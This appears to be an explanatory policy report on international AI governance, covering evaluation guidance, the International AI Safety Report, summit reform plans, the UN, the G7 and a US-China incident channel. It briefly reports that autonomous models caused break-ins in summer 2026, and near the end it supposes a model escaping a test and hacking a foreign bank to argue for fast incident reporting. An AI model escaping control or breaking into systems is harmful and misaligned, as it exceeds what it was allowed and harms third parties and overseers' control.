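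The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and "capability elicitation", which means working to get the best performance a model can give. The guidance was timely because the White House accord gives its external auditors no testing standard. Auditors who test models could adopt this one, although it won't help them check a company's internal controls.

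The network took 20 months to produce that document, and its members plan to focus next on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Models acting by themselves caused the break-ins of summer 2026, so official guidance is behind the problem. In July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its launch, without China or India. NIST says that the American body takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so China seems unlikely to join soon. Excluding China may be sensible for sharing sensitive results, but it means the summits' main technical institution lacks the country with the strongest developers outside the United States.

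### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because models change so much within a year.

Independent experts write the AI report and decide what goes in it. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to disown the result. Leaving the final decision to experts gives the AI report less political weight but makes it faster and more independent, which was probably the right choice for a subject that changes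 this quickly.

The 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. This matters for judging the summits because pre-deployment testing was the central promise of Bletchley.

It is much harder to identify a government decision that the report changed. Governments have kept supporting it, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi, but this shows only that they find it acceptable. Better evidence would be a law, budget or test programme whose official papers relied on the report's findings, ideally where officials had planned something else. The report may also influence decisions without leaving a trace, by giving officials from different countries the same facts and vocabulary before they negotiate. The New Delhi declaration is some evidence against this, since governments left safety out of it even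 though they had the most complete edition of the report so far.

Without the Bletchley summit, scientists would still have reviewed the evidence on AI risk, as they do for most subjects, but experts nominated by the US and Chinese governments probably would not have commented on the same draft within months.

### What researchers wanted from Paris

Dennis and colleagues proposed three tests of success for the Paris summit in an article GovAI published about a month beforehand. The summit should secure the future of the series, obtain senior engagement from both the United States and China, and show progress on earlier commitments while setting new targets.

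The Paris summit did reasonably well on the future of the series, which has had a next host lined up ever since. Its record on engagement was mixed, since the American vice president came but the United States refused to sign the statement that China signed. It did worst on past commitments. Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main place for tracking companies' safety promises, with more Chinese developers signing up. Two more Chinese developers joined, but the governments' statement did not name any company that had missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

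They also suggested that locking in earlier promises might matter more than strengthening them. That advice looks better now that Anthropic and other leading developers have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. If a summit had asked each signatory for an annual progress report, these developers would at least have had to explain the change to the governments they had made the promises to.

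### The Oxford plan for a more formal series

The Oxford memo, from the same period, dealt with how the summits should be organised. Velasco and colleagues thought that improvising had worked for two summits but that the series would lose its focus as hosts changed. They wanted the most capable AI systems to remain the main focus, and proposed two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading AI companies taking part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to more countries and discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

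| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A summit every year, with smaller meetings in between | The gaps between summits have grown, from about 7 months to 9, 12 and now 16 |
| A small permanent team to keep records and follow up promises | Not adopted; each host runs its own summit |
| Two tracks, with a core group for advanced AI | Not adopted |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead, by bids and a vote, rotating between regions | Partly: hosts are known earlier, but no formal bidding or voting system has emerged |
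| Past, present and future hosts plan together | Informal cooperation only |
| An agenda covering several years, set by a committee | Not adopted; the host sets it |
| Regular contact with the UN and the institutes' network | Partly, through meetings and speeches |

Hosting has become more predictable. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the country's offer two years in advance and said the Council had told officials to work with India, then the next host. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president also looked forward to collaborating with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The summits have alternated between Europe and Asia, and the 2028 summit would be the sixth in that pattern. No country in Africa or the Americas has hosted one.

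A permanent team would be the most useful of the missing pieces. Velasco and colleagues admit that more structure has drawbacks. A prime minister works harder for a summit that reflects the country's own priorities, and governments may stay away if formal rules constrain them too much. Where the team is based also matters, since China is not an OECD member and might not trust a secretariat there. But a team that only tracked promises would not stop a host from choosing its own theme. The Swiss Federal Council says it wants partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", yet its August 2026 plans include no such tracking.

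The two-track idea is harder to defend as written. The memo suggests 16 possible members for Track 1, including China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, but none from Africa or Latin America. Governments in those regions would be invited to discuss the benefits of AI while others negotiated about its dangers, including those that cross borders. Only Track 1 members could host, which would have ruled out Switzerland. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues so that the major AI powers will come, and few countries are more neutral than Switzerland. A core group would be easier to accept if other governments could join any text they were willing to follow.

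### The United Nations

The summits now compete with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The UN has also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform the dialogue, and this panel competes with the International AI Safety Report.

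The UN's main advantage is that every country belongs by right, whereas a government with no AI industry could attend the earlier summits only if it was invited. The UN also has permanent staff who can carry work over from one year to the next.

That breadth does not guarantee outsiders much influence. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister, made his call for a genuinely multi-stakeholder process on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired that year. He said that the UN should set an example in its own practices, which suggests the coalition thought those practices could be better. Dennis and colleagues consider the UN good at bringing China and other countries together to discuss norms, but badly suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers. More than 170 countries would take a long time to agree on details such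 as how many attempts a model should have at a hacking task.

### China's institutions and the G7

At the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts annually in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The proposal is attractive to developing countries because Chinese developers offer capable models that anyone can download, and a Chinese-led body could combine discussion of rules with access to technology. However, the United States is very unlikely to let such a body examine American models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the wider problem.

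The G7 has the opposite membership but is limited in a similar way, because China, according to Dennis and colleagues, does not regard Western-led groups such as the G7 and the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance. Within its own circle, though, the G7 has handled public reporting better than the summits have. The OECD publishes companies' reports on the Hiroshima code, while the summits have no equivalent for the promises made in Seoul or New Delhi.

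### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The newest competitor to the summits is a bilateral arrangement between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that, at talks in New York, economic officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats.

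*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The quoted sentences don't specify what counts as an incident, who will answer a call or how quickly a government must report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the presidents ended their meeting without a formal AI agreement. A few days later Trump played down the idea, telling reporters "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", according to Rugaber and colleagues. But on 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries had launched the dialogue.

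Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. A call within hours to explain what had happened and how to stop the model could keep the accident from becoming a military crisis. A summit can't do this, because the next one might be a year away and nobody would discuss a live security failure in front of 40 companies.

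But the American official on the call can only pass on what the company has told the government. Companies have up to 15 days to report under California's law, and under the White House accord, reports go to each company's own directors. Unless both countries require their developers to report escapes almost immediately, the official who answers may know less than the caller.

### What only a mixed summit can offer

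Most of the ways governments have tried to obtain promises from AI companies reach only the companies of one country or one group of allies. In Seoul, however, China's Zhipu AI signed the same text as OpenAI. Zhipu did not follow through, so the achievement was only a signature. Still, the UN has no comparable list of company promises, and private talks between two governments cannot produce one.

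Dennis and colleagues add that the summit series was, apart from the UN, the only international AI forum in which China considered itself a founding member. A host can therefore bring together Chinese and American officials, their companies and independent scientists without either government having to join a forum led by the other. The new bilateral dialogue weakens this argument, since the two governments no longer need a third country to bring them together. The argument still partly holds, because companies and scientists have most of the knowledge about how incidents happen, and incidents would also harm other countries.

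Adding more venues mainly burdens small governments. A ministry with two AI specialists has to choose which meetings to skip, while the United States, China and the largest companies can send someone to all of them. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider lists the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the AI for Good summit, UNESCO's ethics forum and the OECD among the places where countries already discuss AI. Schneider promises to build on the earlier summits and to help less well-resourced communities navigate these venues.

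The Geneva summit could help the other venues by producing something they lack, such as a shared definition of an AI incident with a list of what a developer should report in the first 24 hours. American and Chinese companies could help write them, the institutes' network could test them on past cases, and Washington and Beijing could then use them on their own channel without negotiating every term.
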